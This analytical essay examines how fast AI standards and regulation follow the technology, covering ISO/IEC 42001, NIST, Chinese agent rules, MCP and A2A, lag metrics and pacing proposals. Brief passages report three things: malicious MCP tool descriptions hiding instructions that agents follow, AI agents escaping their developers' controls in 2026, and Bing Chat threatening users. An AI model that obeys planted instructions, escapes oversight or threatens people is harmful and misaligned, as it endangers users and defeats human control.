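ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2017, and it first met in April 2018. It published a standard vocabulary in July 2022 and guidance on managing risk in February 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December 2023, five years and eight months after the first meeting. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets a policy on AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, and keeps reviewing its work. Outside auditors can certify such organisations, but the standard for the auditors was not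 published until July 2025.

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared a year after ChatGPT, but the committee had begun work long before and did not have to change much, because the standard does not depend on how any model works. This independence is also its weakness. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that ISO 27001, a similar standard for information security, governs how a company is run, while AI also needs standards for what the product does, and that the same model may behave differently when the inputs change.

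The US standards agency NIST works faster because it does not need votes from national bodies. In January 2021, Congress told it to write a framework for managing AI risk within two years. NIST asked for public comments that July and published the framework on 26 January 2023, about three weeks late. Most of the text was written before ChatGPT came out, so the framework needed a supplement on generative AI. President Biden's executive order on AI gave NIST 270 days to produce one, and NIST published it on the day of the deadline, 26 July 2024.

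The framework is not binding by itself, as Wasi and colleagues note, but states can give it some legal force. Texas, for example, offers a legal defence to companies that follow it. This works a little like Europe's presumption of conformity, except that the framework did not have to be formally requested or listed first.

NIST started late on AI agents. In January 2026 it asked for information on how to secure them, and in February, almost three years after Auto-GPT, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. In China, the CAC and two other bodies published a policy on agents on 8 May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, and the national committee on information security issued guidelines on using agents safely on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*). Neither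 document is binding. The share of Chinese companies using agents had already risen from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026, according to survey figures in a Xinhua report of November 2026.

China's first binding rule aimed at agents came through the approval process for phones. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry tightened the conditions under which phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents may connect to the network (Xinhua, 6 November 2026). Makers face risk assessments and tests of what the agent is allowed to do, and app developers are to declare whether agents may operate their apps. The ministry could act without a new law because phones already need its approval, as airliners need the FAA's. Agents that run only on a company's servers need no such approval, so the ministry cannot regulate them this way.

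### Agent protocols that spread through use

AI agents need to connect to other software, such as calendars and databases, to be useful. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 AI applications to 50 tools requires developers to write 500 connectors. With one, they write 60, one for each application and one for each tool. Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), on 25 November 2024. OpenAI adopted it four months later, and Google soon after. In April 2025 Google released a companion protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), for agents to work with one another.

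No standards committee had approved A2A or MCP, and both moved to a neutral body only after the industry had chosen them. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for shared software, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund under the same foundation that December, when it counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. Rivals agreed quickly because, in Simcoe's terms, they had little to fight over. Each gained from every tool the others connected, and none had to give up a product.

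Releasing MCP quickly left gaps in its security. The protocol had no standard way to check who was allowed to use a remote tool until a revision in March 2025. In April researchers showed that a malicious tool could hide instructions in its description, which the agent would read and follow. A committee might have caught the missing permissions check, since reviewers of internet standards routinely ask about security. It is less clear that anyone would have foreseen the hidden instructions before people used the protocol.

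China published national standards for connecting AI agents in June 2026, 19 months after MCP's release. The seven documents cover identity, descriptions of what an agent can do, and how agents find each other and use tools. Officials said that MCP and A2A had not produced a consensus and did not fully meet industry's needs, according to Yicai's *The agent internet moves from concept to practice* (2026). The documents are guidance, so Chinese companies can keep using the American protocols.

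### Which standards came quickly

Connection protocols took months because a connection either works or fails. Standards for vocabulary, management systems and labels took longer but were not very difficult, since a committee can agree on them without deciding how safe or fair a system must be. Europe still lacks standards that set those requirements.

China set numerical limits for generative AI unusually quickly. Its national committee on information security published security requirements in February 2024, 15 months after ChatGPT's launch. A provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The committee could set these limits quickly because the government had already decided what counted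 as unacceptable, including political content that most other countries would protect. Europe's JTC 21 has no comparable authority to make that decision for it.

International agreement on the risks of generative AI is further off. In November 2026 China's market regulator said that it and several other countries had developed a guideline on such risks, including deepfakes and the poisoning of models with bad data. The regulator called it the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI (Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026)). ISO standards in information technology take 2.3 years on average. At that pace, the guideline would appear in early 2029, more than six years after ChatGPT's release.

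## Is the lag shrinking or growing?

The lag shows no reliable trend when measured in calendar time. For AI, it is large relative to the technology's pace of improvement, because AI changes several times before a committee working at its usual speed finishes.

### Counting in months

The lag seems to have shrunk a great deal. In the eleven AI cases listed earlier, the median time from a capability's first public appearance to the first binding rule is 25 months, including the unfinished cases. For the older technologies, from steamboats to quantum-resistant encryption, the median is about five years from first sale or wide use and about 20 years from the first working device.

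Most of the difference comes from the choice of cases and dates. The AI lags start when the public first encountered the technology. Starting the chatbot lags at GPT-3 in 2020 adds 30 months to each, and starting at AlexNet in 2012 adds ten years. The eleven cases also cover only three capabilities, and most of the governments are on the list because they acted. The list omits AlphaFold, which had no rule of its own in any major jurisdiction at the end of 2025.

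The first rule anywhere will also tend to come sooner when more governments can regulate a technology, even if each is as slow as before. Suppose each government independently has a 10% chance of regulating a new technology within a year. The chance that at least one does is 41% with five governments and 88% with twenty.

A fairer test uses one government and gives every technology the same amount of time. Four years after first sale or wide use, the US federal government had binding rules on two of six earlier technologies (nuclear energy and recombinant DNA, but not steamboats, cars, aeroplanes or high-frequency trading). Deepfakes and chatbots are the only AI capabilities in the list that have reached the four-year mark, and neither had a federal rule by then. This is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because even if the chance of a rule within four years were still one in three,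 neither of two technologies would have one 44% of the time.

The time it takes to write rules and standards shows no steady trend either. OSHA's average for workplace rules rose in the 1990s and then fell, and most of the slowdown in internet standards may have come before 2008.

### Counting in technological progress

The relative lag puts the same delays in a different unit:

relative lag = calendar lag ÷ time the technology takes to advance by a fixed amount

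The first European AI standard, EN 18286, took 41 months to go from the Commission's request in May 2023 to legal effect in October 2026. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. At that rate, almost three such advances could have happened in the time Europe took to produce one standard.

Changing the end date hardly affects this ratio. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June 2026, which gives 2.6, and Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July, which gives 2.7. The start date matters more. The 41 months start at the Commission's request, an administrative event, so they leave out the wait before it. Starting at ChatGPT's launch gives 3.3, and starting at AlexNet gives 12. The last figure is misleading because it assumes that AI advanced as fast in 2013 as in 2026.

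The 14-month figure is also less certain than it looks, mainly because of its end point. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put the best score at launch at 6.3%, with most leading models at zero, which barely changes the starting point. But in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). If no model could have matched the expected answers to those seven, the highest possible score on the old set was 86%, and nobody would have called it solved. QbitAI also recalls that Epoch's page of sample problems once warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

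The answer is different if we look at price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changes on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. They found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years.

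At that rate, a tenfold fall in price takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(13) months, or 10.8, so the relative lag of EN 18286 is 3.8 tenfold falls. If the fixed advance is instead a halving of the price, which takes 3.2 months, the relative lag is 12.6 halvings. The two figures differ only because the fixed advance is a different size.

| Calendar lag of EN 18286 | Months | Advances like Tier 4 | Tenfold price falls | Price halvings |
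|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to adoption | 38 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 11.6 |
| Request to legal effect | 41 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| ChatGPT's launch to legal effect | 46 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 14.3 |

A relative lag is therefore useful mainly for comparing technologies, and the price data allow this. AI's price has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These multiples must compare exponential rates, since dividing AI's 13-fold yearly fall by 18 would imply that batteries get more expensive every year. The next table uses the multiples to calculate how far each price would fall in 30 months, a typical time for ISO to develop a standard. The periods come from Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* of October 2026.

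| Technology | Period | Years for a tenfold price fall | Tenfold falls in 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2021–2026 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 16 | 0.15 |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 48 | 0.05 |

A committee that took as long over AI as over batteries would face 18 times the relative lag. The newer technologies in the table don't always improve faster, though. Computing got cheaper much faster from 1940 than batteries did from 1991. The figures therefore show that AI is unusually fast, not that technology in general is accelerating. The AI series is also short. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, dates the 13-fold rate to the period since 2023, and a technology's early years may not be typical of the rest.

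How much a large relative lag matters depends on what the rule contains. EN 18286 covers the procedures a company uses to manage its AI systems, which it can follow whether its models are cheap or expensive. A rule based on a technical quantity, such as a benchmark score or an amount of training compute, goes out of date much sooner.

### The argument that the gap is growing

Wulf Kaal, a law professor, argues in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity* that innovation is speeding up while American agencies are slowing down. Gary Marchant made much the same argument in 2011.

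Kaal blames the lag partly on the legal and evidentiary burdens agencies must meet, which are heavier than they once were. He also blames gridlock in a two-party system. Legislators who agree that a statute is out of date still disagree about how to update it, and they often act only after a crisis. He criticises officials for waiting for a problem, writing a rule meant to be permanent, and then treating it as the best possible one although the technology keeps changing. As a result, a rule on an innovative product is often obsolete before the agency finishes it.

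These reasons are plausible, but the evidence that agencies have slowed down is mixed, both at OSHA and across the federal government. Contested rules are certainly slow, but it is much less clear that they are slower than they were in the 1980s.

The claim that technology is speeding up is far better supported, at least for AI, and faster technology is enough to widen the gap even if government doesn't slow down. An ISO standard in information technology takes about 28 months. At METR's long-run trend since 2019, the length of task that AI can finish doubles about 4.3 times in that period. At the rate since 2023 it doubles 6.5 times, and at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in 2026, 7.8 times. Measured in doublings, the lag of a committee that works at the same speed as before has therefore nearly doubled. This is the strongest evidence for Marchant and Kaal, though it covers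 only one technology and a few years, and AI does better on METR's self-contained tasks than in ordinary work.

To reduce the lag, Kaal proposes that regulators track investment through databases such as CB Insights and PitchBook, which record which start-ups are attracting money. He thinks this could help them see earlier which technologies will need rules and ignore those unlikely to reach the market. It could shorten the waiting time for an obscure technology, but it would have done little for AI, which the European Commission proposed to regulate 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Like patent counts, the method would also need to be checked for how often heavy investment went into a technology that never needed a rule.

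### Replies to the argument

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, argued in 2007 that "the law lags behind" lumps together several different problems. A new technology may need a rule of its own. It may be unclear how an old rule applies to it. An old rule may cover too much or too little once people behave differently, or it may have lost its purpose. AI training on copyrighted work is mostly a problem of unclear rules, since the statutes exist and courts have to decide what they allow. Sexual deepfakes were a case of an old rule covering too little, which Virginia fixed by extending an existing offence.

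Measuring the lag only to the first AI-specific rule leaves out older laws that already apply to AI. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch and more than a year before the EU published the AI Act, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It relied on the EU's general privacy law of 2016, which doesn't mention chatbots. The order took ChatGPT offline in Italy until OpenAI restored it about a month later, after adding privacy notices and controls.

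Existing law still leaves gaps. The privacy authority could act because the dispute concerned personal data, but it could not have required OpenAI to test whether a model helps people make weapons. Marchant's argument is strongest for dangers like this, which no older rule was meant to prevent.

Some lags result from deliberate decisions, such as India's choice to do without a general AI law for now, Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and President Trump's revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI. Faster procedures would not have changed these decisions, whether or not they were right.

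Waiting can also be the better choice when a rule is hard to repeal and its benefits are uncertain. Suppose a new product has an even chance of being seriously harmful. A rule adopted today gains $100 million if the harm is serious and wastes $60 million if it isn't, for an average gain of $20 million. Waiting a year would settle the question but allow $20 million of harm if the danger is real. Waiting then gains $80 million half of the time and nothing otherwise, or $40 million on average. If the year's delay would instead allow $70 million of harm, waiting gains only $15 million on average, and the legislature should act now. The better choice depends on how much harm the delay would allow, which the length of the lag doesn't measure.

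Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, goes further. He thinks people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and that courts, recalls and consumer protection agencies can deal with most harm once it appears. That works fairly well for a defective product whose maker can pay compensation, but much worse for harm that nobody can undo, such as a schoolgirl's classmates seeing a fake nude image of her.

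Some AI rules, such as China's chatbot measures and California's law on frontier models, now apply before harm occurs. Such rules are probably the best answer to the claim that law must always trail technology, but they protect only against dangers their drafters foresaw.

### The Governance Lag Index

Failure-First, a small research project on how AI models and robots fail, has tried to measure the lag for AI. Its *How long does it take for a government to respond* gives a median of 2,032 days, or about 67 months, from the first public report of a failure to the point at which a regulator could act on it. The project concludes that regulation arrives after the technology it was meant for has been replaced.

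The index records four dates for each failure: the first public documentation, the first non-binding framework that covers it, the binding law, and the start of enforcement. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, defines it as

GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

The dates in the middle cancel, which leaves T_enforce − T_doc, so an error in the enforcement date changes the total by the same amount.

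The median rests on nine cases. Failure-First collected 90, but the other 81 are censored, meaning they had not reached enforcement and so have no known total lag. Because fewer than half of the 90 have finished, the median for the full set is unknown. The nine lags range from 65 days, for a recall after a Waymo robotaxi's near miss with a school bus, to 3,008 days, for racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The reports on COMPAS date from 2016, and the project ends the lag in 2024. COMPAS is American software, so if the 2024 date refers to the EU's AI Act, the lag ended with a law that doesn't apply where people were using the program.

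Other versions of the index differ from this one. In an early version with ten events, the longest lag was 3,362 days, from a 2013 paper on images that fool computer vision to a non-binding NIST document. A later version has 133 entries, but Failure-First says that only one lag in it can be fully computed, not nine. That lag is for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads. It is listed as 1,421 days, ending in "pending enforcement". Counted from September 2022, it ends around 2 August 2026, when the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin. The EU has since postponed those duties by at least 16 months. If the project meant that date, this lag is no longer complete.

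Wedd's standard for a finished case is also very strict. He treats prompt injection as uncovered because no jurisdiction has enforced a statute that specifically requires developers to guard against it. But laws seldom name a particular fault, and a company whose assistant leaked customers' records through prompt injection would still have to answer under privacy law, much as a factory owner is liable for an accident that no regulation describes. In four of Failure-First's cases, a general framework existed before anyone documented the attack. Failure-First argues, fairly, that such frameworks created an appearance of coverage without any duty to report the incident or any plan for dealing with it.

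Wedd's comparison of AI with other industries is the least convincing part of the analysis because it mixes emergency orders with new laws. It sets AI's lag of at least 40 months, which has not yet ended, against 4.5 months for aviation, 4 months for nuclear power, about 7 years for medicines and 82 months for finance. The aviation figure runs from the first 737 MAX crash to the grounding of the aircraft, which regulators ordered under powers they already had. The finance figure runs from the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 to the Volcker Rule of 2015, which needed a new statute and then a new regulation. AI is not the slowest when similar measures are compared. Among emergency orders, the Waymo recall took 65 days and the American grounding of the 737 MAX took 135. Among new laws, the AI median of 67 months is shorter than finance's 82.

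Failure-First makes a different mistake in its table of industries, which compares regulatory delay in some industries with regulatory lag in others. Its figures of 12 to 36 months for aviation and 24 to 48 for nuclear power are times for approving a new aircraft or reactor design. A new aircraft can't carry passengers while it waits for its certificate, whereas AI systems are in use throughout the lag.

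Wedd acknowledges some of these limits. He calls the index a proposal that still needs validation, and he points out that companies often find failures months before the public does, so the real lag is longer than the public one. December's announcement about cryptography is a good example. But the 67-month figure is best ignored until somebody publishes a version that counts the unfinished cases and ends every case with the same kind of event.

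### Robots and the three lags

Embodied AI is AI that acts through a physical machine, such as a warehouse robot or a humanoid. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026), who heads research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, proposes a way to measure the lag for it. He divides the lag into the time until officials can see what robots are doing to work (the observational lag), the time until they respond (the institutional lag), and the time until help reaches the workers who lose out (the distributive lag).

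His definition of a response is the most useful part. The lag ends when a government changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers actual support. This is looser than Failure-First's test, since a formal review can end the lag years before any enforcement, but it excludes public statements and early consultations, which make governments look quicker than they are.

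Liu also wants each lag reported together with its coverage, because a ministry that responds within a month to every deployment it knows about may still be failing if it knows about only a tenth of them. Today's figures don't show coverage. Factories had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees worldwide in 2024, but that figure doesn't show which robots run on general AI models, which tasks they took over or how workers' hours changed. Job titles can miss the change too, since a warehouse can move all of its internal transport to robots while every worker keeps the same title.

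Liu's paper contains no measured lags. He says that there is little evidence on robots with general AI models, that most are still in research, pilots or early sales, and that the cost of installing and certifying them may slow their spread. He also says that a lag doesn't mean a lack of rules. The EU's machinery law and existing robot safety standards already cover physical hazards, though neither covers effects on employment.

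Liu's example of a trigger shows how hard the next step will be. A review of a warehouse operator would start if its robots' working hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. He calls these numbers illustrative. An operator that cut workers' hours by 9% a year would never trigger the review, even though those hours would fall by 38% over five years. A second condition, on platforms that control more than half of a region's automated work, might catch some of these operators but not the small ones.

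### Changing the dates and the indicator

Whether rules for AI have come faster or slower than rules for older technologies depends on the start date chosen for AI. For technologies since 1940, the median lag from a first working device or paper to a first binding rule is about six years. If chatbots began with GPT-3, China took about three years and the EU about four, so AI looks faster. If they began with AlexNet, the lags are about eleven and twelve years, and AI looks slower. Both are defensible dates for the first working technology.

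The order in which governments acted is much more stable. Moving the start date changes every government's lag by the same number of months, so China still comes first on chatbots, followed by Utah, the EU and South Korea. Counting to the date the duties apply gives the same order. The order on deepfakes doesn't change either, with Virginia acting before China and China long before Congress. Comparisons between governments facing the same technology are therefore more reliable than comparisons between centuries.

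AI's relative lag is above one for every start and end date tried here, but that depends on the size of the price fall used as the unit. If the unit is a ten-thousandfold fall, which takes 43 months, the relative lag of EN 18286 is just under one. The ratio between technologies doesn't depend on the unit, so AI's price falls 18 times faster than that of batteries whether we count in halvings or ten-thousandfold falls. Price is the only indicator available for all five technologies, but a battery safety committee worries more about new chemistry than about cost.

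## What could shorten the lag for AI, and what it would cost

AI's relative lag shrinks if rules come sooner or if AI advances more slowly. Most proposals aim for earlier rules, and each mainly shortens one stage of the lag. Writing rules faster, for instance, does not help with a danger that no official has noticed.

### Shortening the waiting time

Legislators can remove most of the waiting time for a danger they foresee by setting a threshold in advance, as the EU and California did with training compute, so that duties start when a developer crosses it. But the threshold can be too high. California's is 10^26 operations. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer. If the state counts operations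 as Anthropic does, then 14 months after Governor Newsom signed the law, it does not cover most of this leading lab's new models.

Mandatory reporting before release lets officials start drafting rules while only the developer has the new capability. China already makes providers of public chatbots register and pass a security assessment before launch. The American attempt failed when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, after which the Commerce Department had proposed a rule on reporting models and computing power. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warned that the revocation might stall the rule permanently.

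Reports are also limited by what the developer discloses. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Requiring developers to report to the government would partly solve this problem, since officials can read documents without publishing them. But the public could not check whether the officials had acted on what they read.

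Licensing goes further, because the developer has to satisfy the regulator before anyone can use the product. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. AI developers would then be in a similar position to aircraft makers, whose products the FAA can ground within days. The drawback is that users would have to wait for safe models as well as dangerous ones.

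### Shortening the writing time

An interim specification is a short official text that companies can follow until the full standard is ready. China's committee on information security published its requirements for generative AI as a technical document in February 2024, 14 months before the full national standard came out in April 2025. The danger is that nobody replaces the interim text, as happened with most of the industry standards that OSHA adopted in its first two years. An expiry date would force a revision but leave a gap if the revision came late.

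Codes of practice are quick because a small group can write them without a round of national votes. The EU's code for general-purpose models took a little over nine months, but Meta refused to sign it. The United States relied even more on voluntary commitments in September 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House body, the SI Force, has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Three months from signature to deadline is far quicker than any statute. But two weeks before the accord, a coalition argued in a letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that voluntary transparency reaches only as far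 as the companies allow. The coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits and government standards.

Legislators can also write a general duty and leave the technical detail to an agency, which can revise that detail without another vote. In September 2026 senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty could apply before any tests had been agreed on.

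Delegating rulemaking to an agency can simply move the delay from the legislature to the agency. OSHA has this kind of delegated authority and takes almost eight years to issue a significant rule. The agency's burden of proof probably matters more than the delegation. An AI statute could ease that burden by listing the abilities that trigger testing, such as help with making biological weapons, much as Congress listed air pollutants for the EPA. Clear wording has also become more important since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

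### Shortening the application time

Staged duties let the simple parts of a law apply while companies prepare for the rest. The EU's bans on uses such as social scoring took effect less than seven months after the AI Act's publication. Staging failed for the high-risk duties, which had fixed dates but relied on standards that did not exist. The Commission's 2025 proposal to tie those dates to the arrival of standards would have protected companies if they were late, but it would have let a slow standards committee delay the law.

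Governments can require a technical document from their suppliers without waiting for a general law, though companies that don't sell to the government can ignore the requirement. Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which spread through an American executive order and the purchasing rules that followed. They want AI systems to carry a similar file on bias, energy use and the origins of training data.

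Trial schemes, often called regulatory sandboxes, let a few companies test a product under a regulator's supervision while the regulator learns which requirements work. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial services in 2016 and accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to its first two rounds. The AI Act requires each EU country to set up or join one for AI. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is exempt from fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage.

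The safety of a trial scheme depends on how well it is supervised. Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars under few conditions, and on 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later.

### When waiting costs more than acting

All of these remedies bring forward rules that may turn out to be wrong. Let p be the probability that a danger is real and C the cost of a rule if the danger is not real. Let D be the damage that waiting allows if it is real. D includes the harm itself and the extra cost of imposing a rule on an entrenched industry, as Britain found in 1817, when it already had thousands of boilers. Acting now is better when

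p × D > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + D). The right-hand side is the break-even probability, above which legislators should not wait.

Suppose the harm starts at $1 million a month and legislators wait 28 months, the average time for an ISO standard in information technology. If the harm doubles every d months, the total is

D = $1 million × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(28/d) − 1)

The table gives the break-even probability for an unnecessary rule that costs $60 million before repeal, and for one that costs $300 million because it stays in force five times as long. All the figures are invented.

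| Harm doubles every | Damage during the wait | Break-even, rule easy to repeal | Break-even, rule hard to repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $43 million | 58% | 87% |
| 12 months | $70 million | 46% | 81% |
| 6 months | $211 million | 22% | 59% |

The faster harm grows, the less certain legislators need to be of the danger before acting. If harm doubles every two years, they should wait unless the danger is more likely than not, but if it doubles every six months, a chance of roughly one in four is enough. The lower threshold applies to AI only if its harm grows as fast as its abilities. Harm may grow more slowly, because companies take time to put new models to use.

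The break-even probability depends on whether the damage from waiting can be repaired and whether the rule can be repealed. If courts and recalls could later repair half of the damage in the fastest case, the probability would rise from 22% to 36%. If the wait could lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion, it would fall to about six in 100,000. A rule that nobody can repeal raises it, as the last column shows. Fast progress also weakens the case for a rule based on a technical number, because the number goes out of date sooner.

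The formula assumes that the rule stops the harm completely, which biases the result towards acting. It also assumes that 28 months will reveal whether the danger is real, which biases the result towards waiting. If nobody collects evidence in that time, legislators will have allowed the damage and will still face the same choice with the same odds.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues collect arguments from several critics of early AI rules who want stronger evidence first. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing law only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue that the probability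 of a catastrophe from advanced AI can't be meaningfully estimated, because there are no past cases to calibrate it. If they are right, any probability put into the formula for a trillion-dollar disaster is a guess, and the result depends on that guess. A group of 17 academics led by Rishi Bommasani took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

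Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence will stay poor unless the law requires somebody to produce it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put hazards in writing, since a court may later read the document. Some effects of AI are also hard to study in a laboratory, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Their paper compares calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics, which is unfair to sincere critics. It also reports that Bommasani's article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. That complaint is reasonable, but it does not answer the article's argument.

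Casper and colleagues make a better point by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, assessing risks, and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

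Critics object that 15 duties would burden developers and gradually lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, and that any later rule would come only if the new information persuaded legislators. Their answer on the burden is convincing for registration, which takes little more than a form, but less so for independent audits, which could be expensive for a company that has just crossed a threshold.

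A process rule can also become a substitute for action. Britain's 1882 boiler law required an inquiry after every explosion, but Britain did not adopt rules on factory boilers for another 20 years.

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reports and monitoring, but did not say what role regulators should play. The two sides disagree mainly about compulsion. Newsom's record follows this distinction fairly well, since he vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence and a year later signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report. The incidents of summer 2026, when groups of AI agents escaped their developers' controls, have since weakened the claim that loss of control is purely hypothetical, but they are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

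### Early standards that outlive their purpose

The Wi-Fi standard of 1999 included an encryption method called WEP, which researchers broke in 2001. Shops and households had already bought the equipment, so many kept using it for years. Starting in 2005, thieves got into the network of the American retailer TJX through a shop's weakly protected Wi-Fi and took at least 45 million card numbers. An early AI standard could also stay in use after its flaws are known if companies build their products and audits around it.

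Wasi and colleagues suggest dividing a standard into modules with version numbers, so that a committee can replace one part without reopening the rest. This would suit a list of tests or a file format, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable, the issue that stalled the European committee.

Incumbents can also capture a standard. Wasi and colleagues warn that standards can shut out smaller firms when they depend on proprietary tools or are expensive to follow. For example, a $1 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion. A compute threshold would protect the start-up as long as its compute stayed below the limit. Incumbents also see the problems first and have the staff to sit on committees, so the companies best able to write an early standard are often the ones it should restrain.

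A national rule that overrides stricter local ones can lock in a first attempt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any federal law on frontier AI mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticizes him elsewhere in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on this point. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. If that remains true of any law Congress passes, states could correct a weak federal rule without waiting for Congress.

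### Slowing the technology instead

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits in November (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

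OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that actually comes next (strictly, to each token, a word or part of one). If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which is the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

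Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it also reflects improvements in training methods. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it much better than compute alone, though not necessarily the right measure. OpenAI's own scores were commercially sensitive, but Pachocki published them anyway. The proposal still lacks most of what a rule needs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

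Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. One is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

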